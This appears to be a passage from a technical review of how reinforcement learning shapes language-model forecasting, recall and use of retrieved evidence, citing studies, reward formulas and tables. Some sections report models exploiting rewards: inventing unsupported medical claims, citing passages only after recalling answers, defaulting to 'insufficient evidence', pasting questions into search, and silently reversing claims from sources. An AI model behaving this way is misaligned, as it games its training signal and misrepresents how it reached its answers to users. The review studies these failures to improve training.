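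Over many questions the honest forecast comes out ahead, but slowly. The difference between the two losses averages 0.09 per question and has a standard deviation of about 0.275, so it takes about 37 independent questions for the average difference to reach two standard errors. For an event of probability $p$ and a forecast that is wrong by $d$, the number of questions is:

$$n = \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

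Smaller errors are much harder to detect. It would take 336 questions to separate a forecast of 0.8 from the honest 0.7.

In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) measured the effect of this noise using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. One copy of a small Qwen model earned more reward the closer it came to the correct answer. For a second copy, Levy treated each answer as a percentage and replaced it with a random draw of 100 or 0, so an answer of 40 had a 40% chance of becoming 100. A third copy earned reward only for correct formatting. After 512 problems, the first copy solved about 75%, the second about 65% on average, and the third about 67.5%, so the random outcomes were no more useful than having no answers. In a note from October 2026, Levy adds that these experiments used a version of GRPO now known to harm calibration, which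 may account for some of the damage.

Noise can also mislead a model that learns from results without changing its weights. In *JockeyBench* (2026), agents forecast races and can revise their prediction methods as results come in. The strongest agents kept their first method unchanged. For the others, revisions helped when they fixed a clear flaw, such as overconfidence, and hurt when they responded to daily noise.

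### A forecaster trained on prediction markets

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date on which betting was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative Brier score. They trained on each question only once, in chronological order, because a second pass would have taught the model what happened. They later added 100,000 questions that a language model had written from sources such as news articles.

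The test set had 1,265 questions, all with forecast dates after the last training question was resolved. The table compares the original model, OpenAI's o1 and the market with two versions of the model trained on the larger set. ReMax is a training algorithm that subtracts a baseline from each reward, and the ReMax forecasts in the table combine seven attempts per question.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
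|---|---|---|
| Original 14B model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven attempts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Market price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The ReMax model was significantly more accurate than o1, which is probably far larger, and it closed about two-fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. In a simulation that placed one bet on every question, it made a profit of $52 on bets that cost $433. Nearly all of the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%, so the model's forecasts contained some information that those prices did not reflect.

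Ordinary GRPO had pushed the forecasts to extremes. Without safeguards, 39.3% were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. In one example, the model's output described it as improbable that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, and gave a probability of 0.000. When Turtel and colleagues stopped dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%, but some responses contained gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. They then added penalties for both problems and for leaving out an explanation. With these penalties and the larger training set, 13.1% of forecasts were extreme and gibberish was less common.

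### Why GRPO produces overconfidence

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) explain in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* why the division matters. Suppose the true probability in the strike question is 0.7, and half the rollouts forecast 0.9 while the other half forecast 0.7. All of them are scored against the same outcome. The table shows the advantage of the 0.9 forecasts. The 0.7 forecasts get the same numbers with the opposite sign.

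| | Strike ends (70%) | Strike continues (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the division | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| With the division | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

Without the division, the overconfident forecast usually gains a little but occasionally loses a lot, so it loses on average. The division makes gains and losses equal in size, as it did with penalties for wrong answers, so GRPO reinforces the overconfident forecast because it wins more often.

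In general, let $\sigma_1$ be the spread of the group's rewards when the event happens and $\sigma_0$ the spread when it does not. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, show that in large groups the division makes training aim not for the true probability $p$ but for:

$$\tilde{p} = \frac{p/\sigma_1}{p/\sigma_1 + (1-p)/\sigma_0}$$

In the example, $\sigma_1$ is 0.04 and $\sigma_0$ is 0.16, so the target is 0.90 instead of 0.70. Bereket and Leskovec found that the bias reinforces itself. It is negligible when the forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but once they gather above 0.5, $\sigma_0$ exceeds $\sigma_1$ and the penalty for overconfidence shrinks. The forecasts then become more extreme, which increases the bias further.

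They tested this on artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes" answers. A minimal model chose a probability between 1% and 99% for each category. After training with ordinary GRPO, it chose 1% for every category with a true rate below 50% and 99% for every category with a rate above 50%. Its ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. They also trained Qwen3-4B on results from real experiments to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a pattern of gene activity in cells. The ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. In both experiments, accuracy was almost the same with or without the division, because accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls.

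These experiments used the logarithmic score. Ye and colleagues trained a much larger model with each of the two scores and found that the division made its probabilities worse both times. They also show that when a question has more than two possible outcomes, the division doesn't always sharpen the forecast and can instead flatten it or shift probability between outcomes.

### Steadier targets

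Removing the division corrects the target but does not remove the noise. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) studied forecasts, made during American football games, of which team would win. Rewarding each forecast against the final result failed because the result is a single random draw and because training on the final probability made the reasoning incoherent.

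To reduce the noise, they replaced each game's result with the share of past games that teams in the same situation went on to win. For an event with a true probability of 0.7, the standard deviation is 46 percentage points for a single result and about 5 for the average of 100 independent results. To protect the reasoning, they used a gradient mask, which applies the update only to the tokens that state the forecast, not to the chain of thought. The reasoning stayed coherent, and the forecast still followed from it. They also trained a version that gives its forecast without reasoning.

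The direct version, with 7 billion parameters, was as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a frontier model that had no training on the task. But the frontier model and a simple statistical estimator both matched its Brier score. If a table of past results is enough for the task, doing well on it is weak evidence that a model can weigh conflicting testimony. Because the mask keeps the reward from reaching the reasoning, the reward also cannot directly teach the model to reason better. And win rates require many comparable cases, which are available for football but not for most strikes and elections.

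For events without close precedents, Levy used the market price as the training target. After training on 512 heavily traded questions, a model with 1.5 billion parameters gave probabilities closer to the market's than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. An earlier attempt to train on actual outcomes had produced models that answered 50% to every question. Prices are much less noisy than outcomes, but training on them rewards a model for agreeing with bettors even when the bettors are wrong.

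According to Levy, incorrect news summaries in the prompt also consistently misled all the models, even at the end of training. For example, one question was whether Israel or Iran would break a ceasefire by a certain date. The summary wrongly stated that the ceasefire had been broken, and the model forecast 100% when the market probability was 0.6%.

### Leaks, delays and shared outcomes

Most trainers have models forecast events that are already over and hide from them everything published after a chosen date. This works only if the outcome doesn't leak, and a model may have learned it in pretraining. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that instructing a model to ignore knowledge from after the chosen date fails, because models cannot reliably identify which knowledge that is. Trainers therefore choose events that took place after the model's training data ended.

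Search engines are another source of leaks. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search, restricted to dates before January 6, 2021, that returned an article on how the Electoral College works. The article contained nothing about the events of that day, but it was relevant to the query only because of them.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. If a data set contains only resolved questions and one of them asks whether a minister will resign before 2030, the answer must be "yes", because the question could not resolve to "no" until 2030. A model could learn to answer "yes" to such questions without reading the evidence. Turtel and colleagues avoided this in their test set by keeping only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed.

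Live training avoids these leaks but is slow. *FutureWorld* (2026) generates about 2,000 questions a day, stores the model's rollouts, and calculates the rewards once the events have happened. Three open models trained this way improved over successive days. But a question about next year's harvest takes a year to produce a reward, so a live system learns mostly from events that resolve quickly.

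Large numbers of questions can also contain less information than they appear to. If the outcomes of $n$ questions all have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, their average is only as informative as:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.1, the 37 questions from the earlier example are worth about 8, and no number of them is worth more than 10. Strikes that depend on the same national wage agreement are correlated in this way. A model trained on them could learn that strikes end quickly when it has really seen the effect of one agreement.

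Forecasts of one event on different dates are an extreme case because they share a single outcome, but they can still be useful. Ye and colleagues trained a model on 1,028 events at several dates each, with different evidence available on each date. Its Brier score was 0.626, compared with 0.668 when they used one date per event. Their Brier score adds up the errors for every possible outcome, so it tends to be higher than scores for yes-or-no questions. The improvement was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

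### Several answers at once

A model that must give one answer has little reason to consider the alternatives. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended RLCR, the reward for correct answers and honest confidence, to lists of answers. The model names $K$ different answers and states a confidence $q_i$ in each, and the reward is:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} z_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i - z_i)^2$$

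where $z_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is correct and 0 if it is not. This makes unlikely answers worth naming. In a list of three, an answer with a 10% chance of being right adds 0.07 to the expected reward if the model states its confidence honestly. Under RLCR with a single answer, the same attempt earns 0.01.

They tested this on medical cases with incomplete information, where several diagnoses could count as correct. A model trained with ordinary RLCR often repeated the same diagnosis across three separate attempts. The model trained to list answers always gave three different diagnoses, covered more of the correct ones (0.77 on their measure, compared with 0.65) and used less than half as many tokens. But its first answer was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. On HotpotQA questions with paragraphs removed, coverage rose from 0.22 to 0.27 and the first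 answer was slightly more accurate. Lists could also be useful when sources conflict, because a model can include the less likely account and give it a low probability.

### Forecasters that search for evidence

In the studies by Turtel and Levy, the best models read evidence that somebody else had collected. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let the model search the web during training and filtered out anything published after the forecast date. They hid market prices because every model that could see the price moved its forecast towards it. Following the price is sensible, but a model learns nothing about other sources from doing so.

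After training on 2,113 questions, the model was less overconfident, and its ECE fell from 0.185 to 0.128. Its Brier score was 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256. Both scores were worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would have earned, so the trained model was still not a useful forecaster on these questions.

One of its rollouts shows that a forecast can score well with little relevant evidence. The question, dated June 11, 2026, was whether Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. After the filter blocked two pages, the model relied on articles from before the 2024 election and speculated about what Trump might do if he won. It forecast 20%, no meeting took place, and its Brier loss was only 0.04. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tries to discourage such forecasts by adding a penalty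 for changing a probability without supporting evidence. On 126 market questions, the resulting model's accuracy closely tracked the market's wherever its confidence was above 70%.

Ye and colleagues tested whether a trained forecaster finds better evidence or makes better use of it. They saved the articles that their model retrieved before and after training and gave each set to several models. The articles retrieved after training improved every model's Brier score, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained model's score was better by about 0.06. It was also better by 0.035 when neither model had any articles, so more than half of the trained model's advantage with the same articles did not depend on reading them. That part probably came from better default probabilities, such as a suitably low probability that a dramatic event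 will happen by a deadline.

Another experiment supports the same conclusion. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, training raised the score of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, from 38.6 to 45.8 on tournament questions, matching the best general models. Forecasting the previous tournament's rate of "yes" answers on every question scores 22.3. According to Afifi and colleagues, the gain was about 7 points when the prompts included research material and 3 when they did not.

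## Making the answer depend on the evidence supplied

A model can't answer forecasting questions from memory, but most questions that people answer from documents are about the past. On those, a reward based only on correctness is the same whether the model remembered the right answer or found it in the documents.

### Practice at remembering

Rewarding correct answers also makes recall more accurate. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions, using a right-or-wrong reward, no documents and no chain of thought. They removed every test question about a fact that appeared in the training questions, and accuracy still rose by about 27% on average in relative terms. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 30% to 46% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries.

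Training had not supplied the test facts, so the models must already have stored many of them, and training mainly made those answers more probable. To see how accessible the answers were, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 responses to each question before training. Of the questions that the models originally got wrong, training fixed about half of those whose correct answer had appeared 9 to 16 times among the samples, and 6% to 13% of those whose correct answer had never appeared. With one or two attempts per question, the trained models did about as well as the untrained ones did with 16 or 32, but the difference between them nearly disappeared at 256 attempts.

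GRPO is well suited to reinforcing rare correct answers. An answer with a 1 in 128 chance turns up in about 6% of groups of eight rollouts, and a lone success gets an especially large advantage. This may explain why the models gained most from the hardest questions. Questions whose correct answer never appeared in 128 samples made up about 18% of the training data, yet training on them alone produced 83% of the gain from the full set. Equally large sets of moderately easy and very easy questions produced 70% and 31%. These percentages are not shares of the total gain, because training on the different sets improves overlapping skills. However, training brought no meaningful improvement on SimpleQA, where the models started at about 4% to 5%.

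Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, separated recall from learning in another way. They trained Qwen3-8B on facts that its pretraining text probably lacked, then tested it on unrelated facts that were common in pretraining text but that it had failed to recall. Reinforcement learning with the GRPO algorithm raised accuracy on these from 0% to 10.1%, while fine-tuning on the same training facts raised it to 1.0%. Repeatedly sampling the model's answers and fine-tuning it on the correct ones raised it to 9.6%, so most of the improvement came from repeated training on the model's own correct answers and little from GRPO's formula.

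A model can write a chain of thought and still be recalling the answer rather than reasoning its way to it. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) trained gpt-oss-20b on trivia questions and raised its accuracy from 60% to 70%, but the model's reasoning did not look better. In many of the newly correct cases, it simply wrote the right answer earlier.

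None of these models had documents to read, so recall was the right skill to learn. Keeping the same reward becomes a problem when a trainer supplies documents.

### Right answers with unsupported claims

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical questions using a tool that searches clinical guidelines, a database of drugs and diseases, and abstracts of medical papers. After searching, the model writes a summary of the evidence, in which each claim should cite a numbered search result, and then gives its answer. Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 38,000 examples with correct answers and well-supported claims. They then used GRPO on 12,000 other questions to compare a reward for correct answers with one that also required grounding in the evidence.

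| Training | Correct answers | Unsupported claims | Coverage of key evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 |
| Examples, then reward for correct answers | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 |
| Examples, then reward that requires grounding | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 |

A claim counts as unsupported if it has no citation or if none of the results it cites supports it. The coverage score, out of 100, measures how well the summary matches the claims physicians thought it should contain. GPT-5.5 scored both measures, and its judgments matched those of physicians on 91% of a sample of 300 cited claims.

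One question concerned a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed diabetes who had survived a heart attack. Both trained models correctly recommended metformin with empagliflozin. The model trained only on correct answers looked up one guideline, then added two claims from memory, one of which was that empagliflozin had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. In that trial, cardiovascular deaths fell by 38%, but major events fell by only 14%. The other model searched for the trial and reported the figure for deaths correctly.

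A single quality score can rise even when responses become less factually supported. Chen and colleagues averaged five ratings of each response, and training on correct answers raised the average from 3.42 to 3.65 out of 5. Ratings for correctness and consistency rose, but the rating for factual support fell from 3.25 to 2.82. The problem also appeared in a larger model with 14 billion parameters, where the share of unsupported claims rose from 15.2% to 30.5%.

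### A gate on the reward

The reward that reversed this pays for a correct answer only if the evidence summary passes a test:

$$R = r_{\text{acc}} \cdot \mathbb{1}[r_{\text{ground}} > 0] + 0.2\,r_{\text{valid}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{ground}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{concise}}$$

Here $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The factor $\mathbb{1}[r_{\text{ground}} > 0]$ is the gate, which equals 1 when the grounding score is positive and 0 otherwise. That score, which Chen and colleagues call the faithfulness reward, is:

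$$r_{\text{ground}} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{n}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i & \text{if every } e_i > 0.7 \\[2ex] -0.5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The summary has $n$ claims. For claim $i$, a small language model estimates the probability that each cited result entails the claim. The support score $e_i$ is the highest of these estimates, or 0 if the claim has no citation. Every $e_i$ must exceed 0.7, so the model writing the summary cannot offset an invented claim with several well-supported ones.

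The remaining terms discourage abuse of the search tool. The term $r_{\text{valid}}$, the share of searches that return relevant text, discourages unfocused queries. The last term, $r_{\text{concise}}$, falls from 0 to −1 as the number of searches rises to eight. Without it, a model could collect many results and cite several for each claim to raise the chance that one fits.

Suppose that a model makes three relevant searches and that, when all its claims pass, their average support is 0.88. The rewards are then:

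| Rollout | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, every claim supported | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Wrong answer, every claim supported | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Right answer, one claim unsupported | −0.09 | 0.91 |
| Wrong answer, one claim unsupported | −0.09 | −0.09 |

Without the gate, a right answer with an invented claim still earns a higher reward than an honest mistake. When Chen and colleagues removed the gate and kept the other terms, the share of unsupported claims rose from 4.7% to 12.8%. Doubling the weight of $r_{\text{ground}}$ to 1 improved coverage slightly, but the model hedged more and its accuracy fell by about one point.

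The gate's accuracy depends on the small model that estimates support, which missed about one in six unsupported claims in a test on 200 examples. A more basic limitation is that the gate checks only what the summary cites, so a model could recall the right drug, search for a passage that recommends it, and receive the full reward. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their reward enforces grounding but cannot show whether the evidence influenced the decision.

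### Removing, replacing and contradicting the evidence

An experimenter can test that influence by changing the evidence and seeing whether the answer changes too. The test, called evidence ablation, has five steps:

1. Ask each question twice with the original documents, and record how often the answer changes by chance.
2. Remove the documents, leaving a note that the search found nothing.
3. Replace them with the same number of documents from an unrelated question, in the same format.
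4. Contradict them by editing the relevant passage to support a different answer, leaving everything else as it was.
5. Compare the answers question by question.

Subtracting the rate of chance changes gives the effect of the evidence:

$$D = P(\text{answer changes} \mid \text{evidence altered}) - P(\text{answer changes} \mid \text{evidence unaltered})$$

Comparing accuracy alone can understate this effect. If irrelevant documents turn 15% of answers from right to wrong and 10% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 5 points even though a quarter of the answers have changed.

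Chen and colleagues ran the removal and replacement steps and compared accuracy:

| Training | Normal evidence | Irrelevant evidence | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 69.6% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| Examples, then reward for correct answers | 74.6% | 69.4% | 67.8% |
| Examples, then reward that requires grounding | 75.1% | 58.5% | 54.6% |

Irrelevant evidence lowered the score of the model trained on correct answers by 5.2 points and that of the model trained with the gate by 16.6. The exact drops are uncertain because the ablation used 800 questions, but the scores for normal evidence are identical to the models' averages on the full benchmarks. The scores with irrelevant evidence don't have this problem, and there the model trained on correct answers scored 11 points higher, so it relied much more on memory. But the gate did not eliminate recall. The model trained with it got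 more than half of these questions right with no evidence, while random guessing would get little more than a quarter right.

If a doctor's search tool failed, the patient would be better off with the model that answers more questions correctly from memory. Those extra correct answers are useful if the model labels them as coming from memory, but the outcome-only reward does not encourage it to do so. The accuracy figures also do not show how often either model would have abstained if the test had allowed it.

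The contradiction step is the hardest to interpret, because the model's memory is also evidence. Suppose a model is 99% sure from memory that the mill fire started in the boiler room, and the experimenter edits a report to blame lightning. If the report's source is right 80% of the time, Bayes' rule says the model's confidence in the boiler room should fall only to 96%, so it would be correct to keep its answer. A model that had no memory of the fire and considered both causes equally likely before reading the report should answer lightning.

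A model that believes everything it reads will also switch its answer when the evidence is edited. To distinguish it from a model that weighs its sources, the experimenter has to make the same edit in a reliable document and an unreliable one. A model with calibrated skepticism should change its confidence more after the edit to the reliable document. Chen and colleagues did not test the model with contradictory evidence, so their results show that training with the gate made it depend on documents, but not that it learned which documents to trust.

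### Counting lucky guesses

To count lucky guesses, *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) records both whether each answer is correct and whether the documents support, barely address or contradict the reasoning behind it. A language model compares the reasoning with each piece of evidence, and the score for each comparison is the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction. The score furthest from zero decides the category. The reasoning is grounded if that score is above 0.5, contradicted if it is below −0.5, and weak if it is in between.

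| Evidence and reasoning | Correct answer | Incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Evidence-based | Grounded error |
| Weak | Weakly supported | Unsupported error |
| Contradicted | Lucky guess | Hallucination |

"Lucky guess" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere, since a correct answer with weak support may also owe its success to luck.

Tamo and colleagues used GRPO to train models on heart diagnoses from hospital records and on questions from the American bar exam. The reward gave one point for valid formatting, up to one for correctness and up to two for grounding. In the medical test, Llama 3.2 3B's score for its top three diagnoses rose from 37.0 to 54.5. The share of evidence-based answers rose from 31.8% to 61.6%, and the share of lucky guesses fell from 6.2% to 3.4%.

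The legal results for Llama 3.1 8B show what happened to the whole grid. Tamo and colleagues report some of these shares directly, and the rest can be calculated from their totals.

| Evidence and reasoning | Correct, before | Correct, after | Incorrect, before | Incorrect, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 19% | 41% | 7% | 22% |
| Weak | 26% | 15% | 26% | 11% |
| Contradicted | 13% | 4% | 10% | 6% |

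Lucky guesses fell by two-thirds, and the share of correct answers with grounded reasoning rose from 33% to 68%. But grounded errors tripled. The documents appeared to support about one in six wrong answers before training and more than half afterwards. Overall accuracy rose only from 57% to 61%, well within the margin of error for such a small test set. Training here changed how answers related to the documents much more than how often they were right, and it made the remaining mistakes harder for a reader to spot. On the medical test, however, grounded errors fell from about 34% to 24%.

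The reward helps explain the legal result. A wrong answer with perfectly grounded reasoning earns three points. A correct answer earns the same if its support score is zero, and only two if the documents flatly contradict it. The model may also have learned to get high scores from the particular language model that measured support during training. When Tamo and colleagues used a different one to measure support in the medical test, the gains were smaller, though all in the same direction.

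Unlike Chen and colleagues, they found that a reward for correctness and formatting alone improved grounding. In the medical test, it raised Llama 3.2 3B's average grounding score from 45 to 56, while the full reward raised it to 77. The two studies measured different things, as Chen and colleagues checked citations claim by claim. The tasks also differed. A model may remember the answer to a standard medical question, but it can only find out what was wrong with a particular patient by reading records it has never seen before.

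### Rewarding the right passages

If someone has already marked which passages settle a question, a trainer can reward the model for finding them. He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, did this for fact-checking. The model receives a claim, searches a collection of documents up to three times, and answers that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. It also lists the passages it relied on. The reward is:

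$$R = 2\,z\,w + \frac{|E \cap G|}{|E \cup G|} + f$$

where $z$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, $E$ is the set of passages the model lists, $G$ is the set that annotators marked, and $f$ is 1 for correct formatting. The fraction is the evidence reward. It reaches 1 only if the two sets are identical, so both missing passages and irrelevant ones lower it. The validity weight $w$ is 1 if the model lists all the marked passages, 0.5 if it lists more than half of them, and 0 otherwise.

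Suppose a claim says that the mill fire began in the boiler room and killed nobody, and annotators marked the inspector's report and the coroner's register as evidence. A model that finds both and answers "supported" earns 4. A model that checks only the cause and gives the same verdict has found half the evidence, so the validity weight $w$ is 0 and it earns 1.5. Without the weight, it would earn 3.5, only half a point less than the model that checked the whole claim.

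He and colleagues saw this kind of shortcut when they trained Qwen2.5-3B without the validity weight. The share of responses that covered all the marked evidence fell sharply after 60 training steps, even though the evidence reward was still active. Restoring the weight prevented the fall. In a separate run without the evidence reward, the model's choice of passages improved for about 40 steps and then got worse.

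Before training, the model gave both the correct verdict and the correct evidence for 19% of claims in FEVER, a standard fact-checking test. After training with the full reward, it did so for 49%. Its verdict accuracy rose only from 63% to 70%, so it had mostly learned to find and cite the right passages.

The validity weight $w$ is always 1 when the correct verdict is "not enough information", because there may be no passages to find. A model whose search has gone badly therefore does better by answering that the evidence is insufficient. That answer is often reasonable, but the model can learn to give it by default. On scientific claims, the trained model met the test's standard for 90% of the claims with insufficient evidence, but for only 11% of the supported claims and 15% of the refuted ones. Part of this difference arises because the test does not require complete evidence for the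 first group.

The evidence reward also depends on complete annotation. If the annotators marked only the coroner's register, a model that instead cited a newspaper independently establishing that the fire killed nobody would lose reward despite relying on good evidence. Such annotation is expensive, and He and colleagues kept only the claims for which GPT-4o chose the right verdict and exactly the marked passages. That filter removes mistakes, but it also tends to remove claims on which careful readers might disagree.

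### Questions that memory cannot answer

A trainer can also change the questions instead of the reward. If the mill, its owner and the fire are all invented, a model cannot answer from memory and must use the documents. An early version of *MemGym* (2026), a test of how well models retain what they read, used real names and numbers, and models without access to their notes still scored between 0.70 and 0.85. After the developers substituted invented names and numbers and fixed some problems in the checking process, the average score was 0.11 without notes and 0.81 with them.

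*PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) trained four small models entirely in invented worlds. A program creates people with relatives and friends, writes an article about each from templates, and asks questions such as "Who is the sister of the friend of Alice's parent?" The model must search the articles one step at a time, and it earns reward only for its final answer, which the program can check exactly. Although the articles contain no real facts, Qwen2.5-7B's score on HotpotQA, which uses real Wikipedia articles, rose from 44 to 64.

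To test whether the models still relied on memory, Kabra and colleagues used pairs of questions that differed only in whether the names were real or invented. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 24 with real names and 16 with invented ones. Afterwards it scored 39 and 41, so familiar names no longer gave it an advantage. Training on real Wikipedia questions instead preserved or widened the gap. The results for the other model families were weaker. Llama 3.2 3B's gap shrank only from 4.8 to 3.8 points, and Phi-4-mini's grew from 7.0 to 8.4.

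Models can also learn shortcuts in invented worlds. Some questions identified people by rare attributes, and the models learned to paste the whole question into the search tool, which immediately found the right article. They stopped breaking questions into steps, and their performance on real questions got worse.

Unfamiliar questions can also come from events after the model's training data ended, as in forecasting questions. Using older questions that the model cannot answer without documents is risky, because training may make them answerable from memory. In the results on recall, training sometimes brought out answers that had not appeared in 128 attempts.

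A trainer can also withhold evidence and reward the model for noticing. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the supporting passages in half of its training examples with related but unhelpful ones. The model must first declare whether the evidence is sufficient, and a wrong declaration ends the scoring, whatever the answer. When the evidence is insufficient, the model may still answer from memory under a warning label, but that answer earns no extra reward.

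This works only if the model has to read the passages to tell the two kinds of example apart. If the examples with sufficient evidence come from one collection of questions and those without it come from another, models tend to answer or abstain according to which collection a question resembles (*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, 2026). Including each question twice, once with the necessary passage and once without, removes that clue.

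Training on fiction could also make a model worse at telling real things from invented ones. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested models trained on confident documents about things that do not exist. It measured the average probability they gave to real things being real, minus the average for invented things. One form of fine-tuning on such documents reduced this difference from 0.94 to 0.62. The models were as sure of real things as before, so the whole decline came from giving invented things a higher probability of being real. The risk is probably smaller in the invented worlds of Kabra and colleagues, because their updates exclude the text of retrieved articles and so never train the model to reproduce it.

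### When the documents are wrong

These methods all teach a model to use documents but give it little reason to doubt them. Tamo and colleagues state that their method assumes the retrieved evidence is reliable, and He and colleagues describe their collection as trusted. In the invented worlds, every article is true by construction, so the best policy there is to believe everything, and more training of this kind would not teach a model to do otherwise. Critics can therefore object that grounding rewards turn a model that ignores its sources into one that defers to them uncritically.

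This could happen under the gated reward. Suppose the model's only search returns the grandson's memoir, and the boiler room is the only possible cause besides lightning. A deferential model writes that lightning started the fire, cites the memoir and answers "lightning". With a support score of 0.95, it earns 0.66 for a wrong answer. A skeptical model writes that the memoir is probably mistaken and answers "boiler room". The memoir does not entail that it is mistaken, so the claim fails the test and the correct answer earns −0.06.

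The skeptical model could still earn the full reward by choosing its claims carefully. If the memoir mentions the insurance claim, the model can report that the author was the owner's grandson, that he wrote fifty years later and that his family stood to gain. The memoir supports all three claims, so the gate opens and the model earns about 1.66. The model can thus earn the full reward for skepticism when the reasons for doubt appear in the documents, but not when they come from general knowledge, such as the tendency of family stories to change over fifty years, unless it can find a source for them. The option to express doubt in this way matters only if the training set contains documents that are wrong.

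EvidenceRL's grid has a similar flaw. It classifies a correct answer as a lucky guess if the documents contradict the model's reasoning. That label is fair when the documents are sound, but a model that recognizes misleading documents and answers correctly gets the same label.

Much of the difficulty comes from treating two tasks as one. A model should report a source's claim accurately, even if the claim is false, and decide separately whether to believe it. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that models often fail at the reporting task by deferring too little to the source. They asked models to summarize 940 pairs of documents that differed only in the central claim, which agreed with the models' presumed beliefs in one version and conflicted with them in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the conflicting claims as written in 67% of cases, 32 percentage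 points less often than the agreeing ones. Some models reversed a claim without indicating that they had changed it.

In the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, this gap was 4 points after training on example responses and 31 points after training on preferences between responses. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help. In its chains of thought, Claude often argued that the source was misinformation and treated that as a reason not to report it. It also treated accurate documents as suspect, and with step-by-step reasoning it reported even the agreeable claims as written only 42% of the time.

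A grounding reward suits the task of reporting what a source says, because accuracy there means matching the source. Applying the same reward to the conclusion would train the model to agree with the source whether or not the source is right. A trainer could instead require grounding only for statements such as "the memoir blames lightning" and score the conclusion against the answer key. The model would then learn when to disagree with a document, provided that the training set mixed reliable and misleading sources or that a grader scored how the model handled the conflict.

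## Mixing reliable and misleading sources in training

The mix of reliable and misleading sources in a training set determines which habits earn the most reward. Suppose the answer to each training question, like the earlier one about the mill's workforce, could be any of hundreds of figures. The model answers 60% of the questions correctly from memory. Each question comes with one source. Half the sources are right 90% of the time, and the other half are right 30% of the time.

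A model scores 0.60 if it follows every source (the average of 0.90 and 0.30), and also if it ignores every source. It scores 0.75 if it follows only the reliable ones and otherwise relies on memory. The number of possible answers matters, because on a yes-or-no question the model could use a source that is wrong 70% of the time by believing the opposite. The table shows how the scores change with the mix of sources. The last column is for a model that misjudges one source in five.

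| Share of sources that are reliable | Follow all | Ignore all | Perfect judgment | Imperfect judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 20% | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

If every source in the training set misleads, a model that ignores them all earns as much reward as one with perfect judgment, and more than one with imperfect judgment. A model's judgment is imperfect while it is still learning, so such a training set penalises attempts to learn. In this example, judging each source earns more reward than trusting all of them or ignoring all of them only if the model's error rate is lower than the share of the rarer kind of source.

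An even mix is not always the best one. Let $m$ be the model's accuracy from memory, $a$ and $b$ the accuracies of the good and bad sources, and $s$ the share of good ones. Perfect judgment then beats the two blanket habits by:

$$\text{judging} - \text{ignoring} = s(a-m), \qquad \text{judging} - \text{following} = (1-s)(m-b)$$

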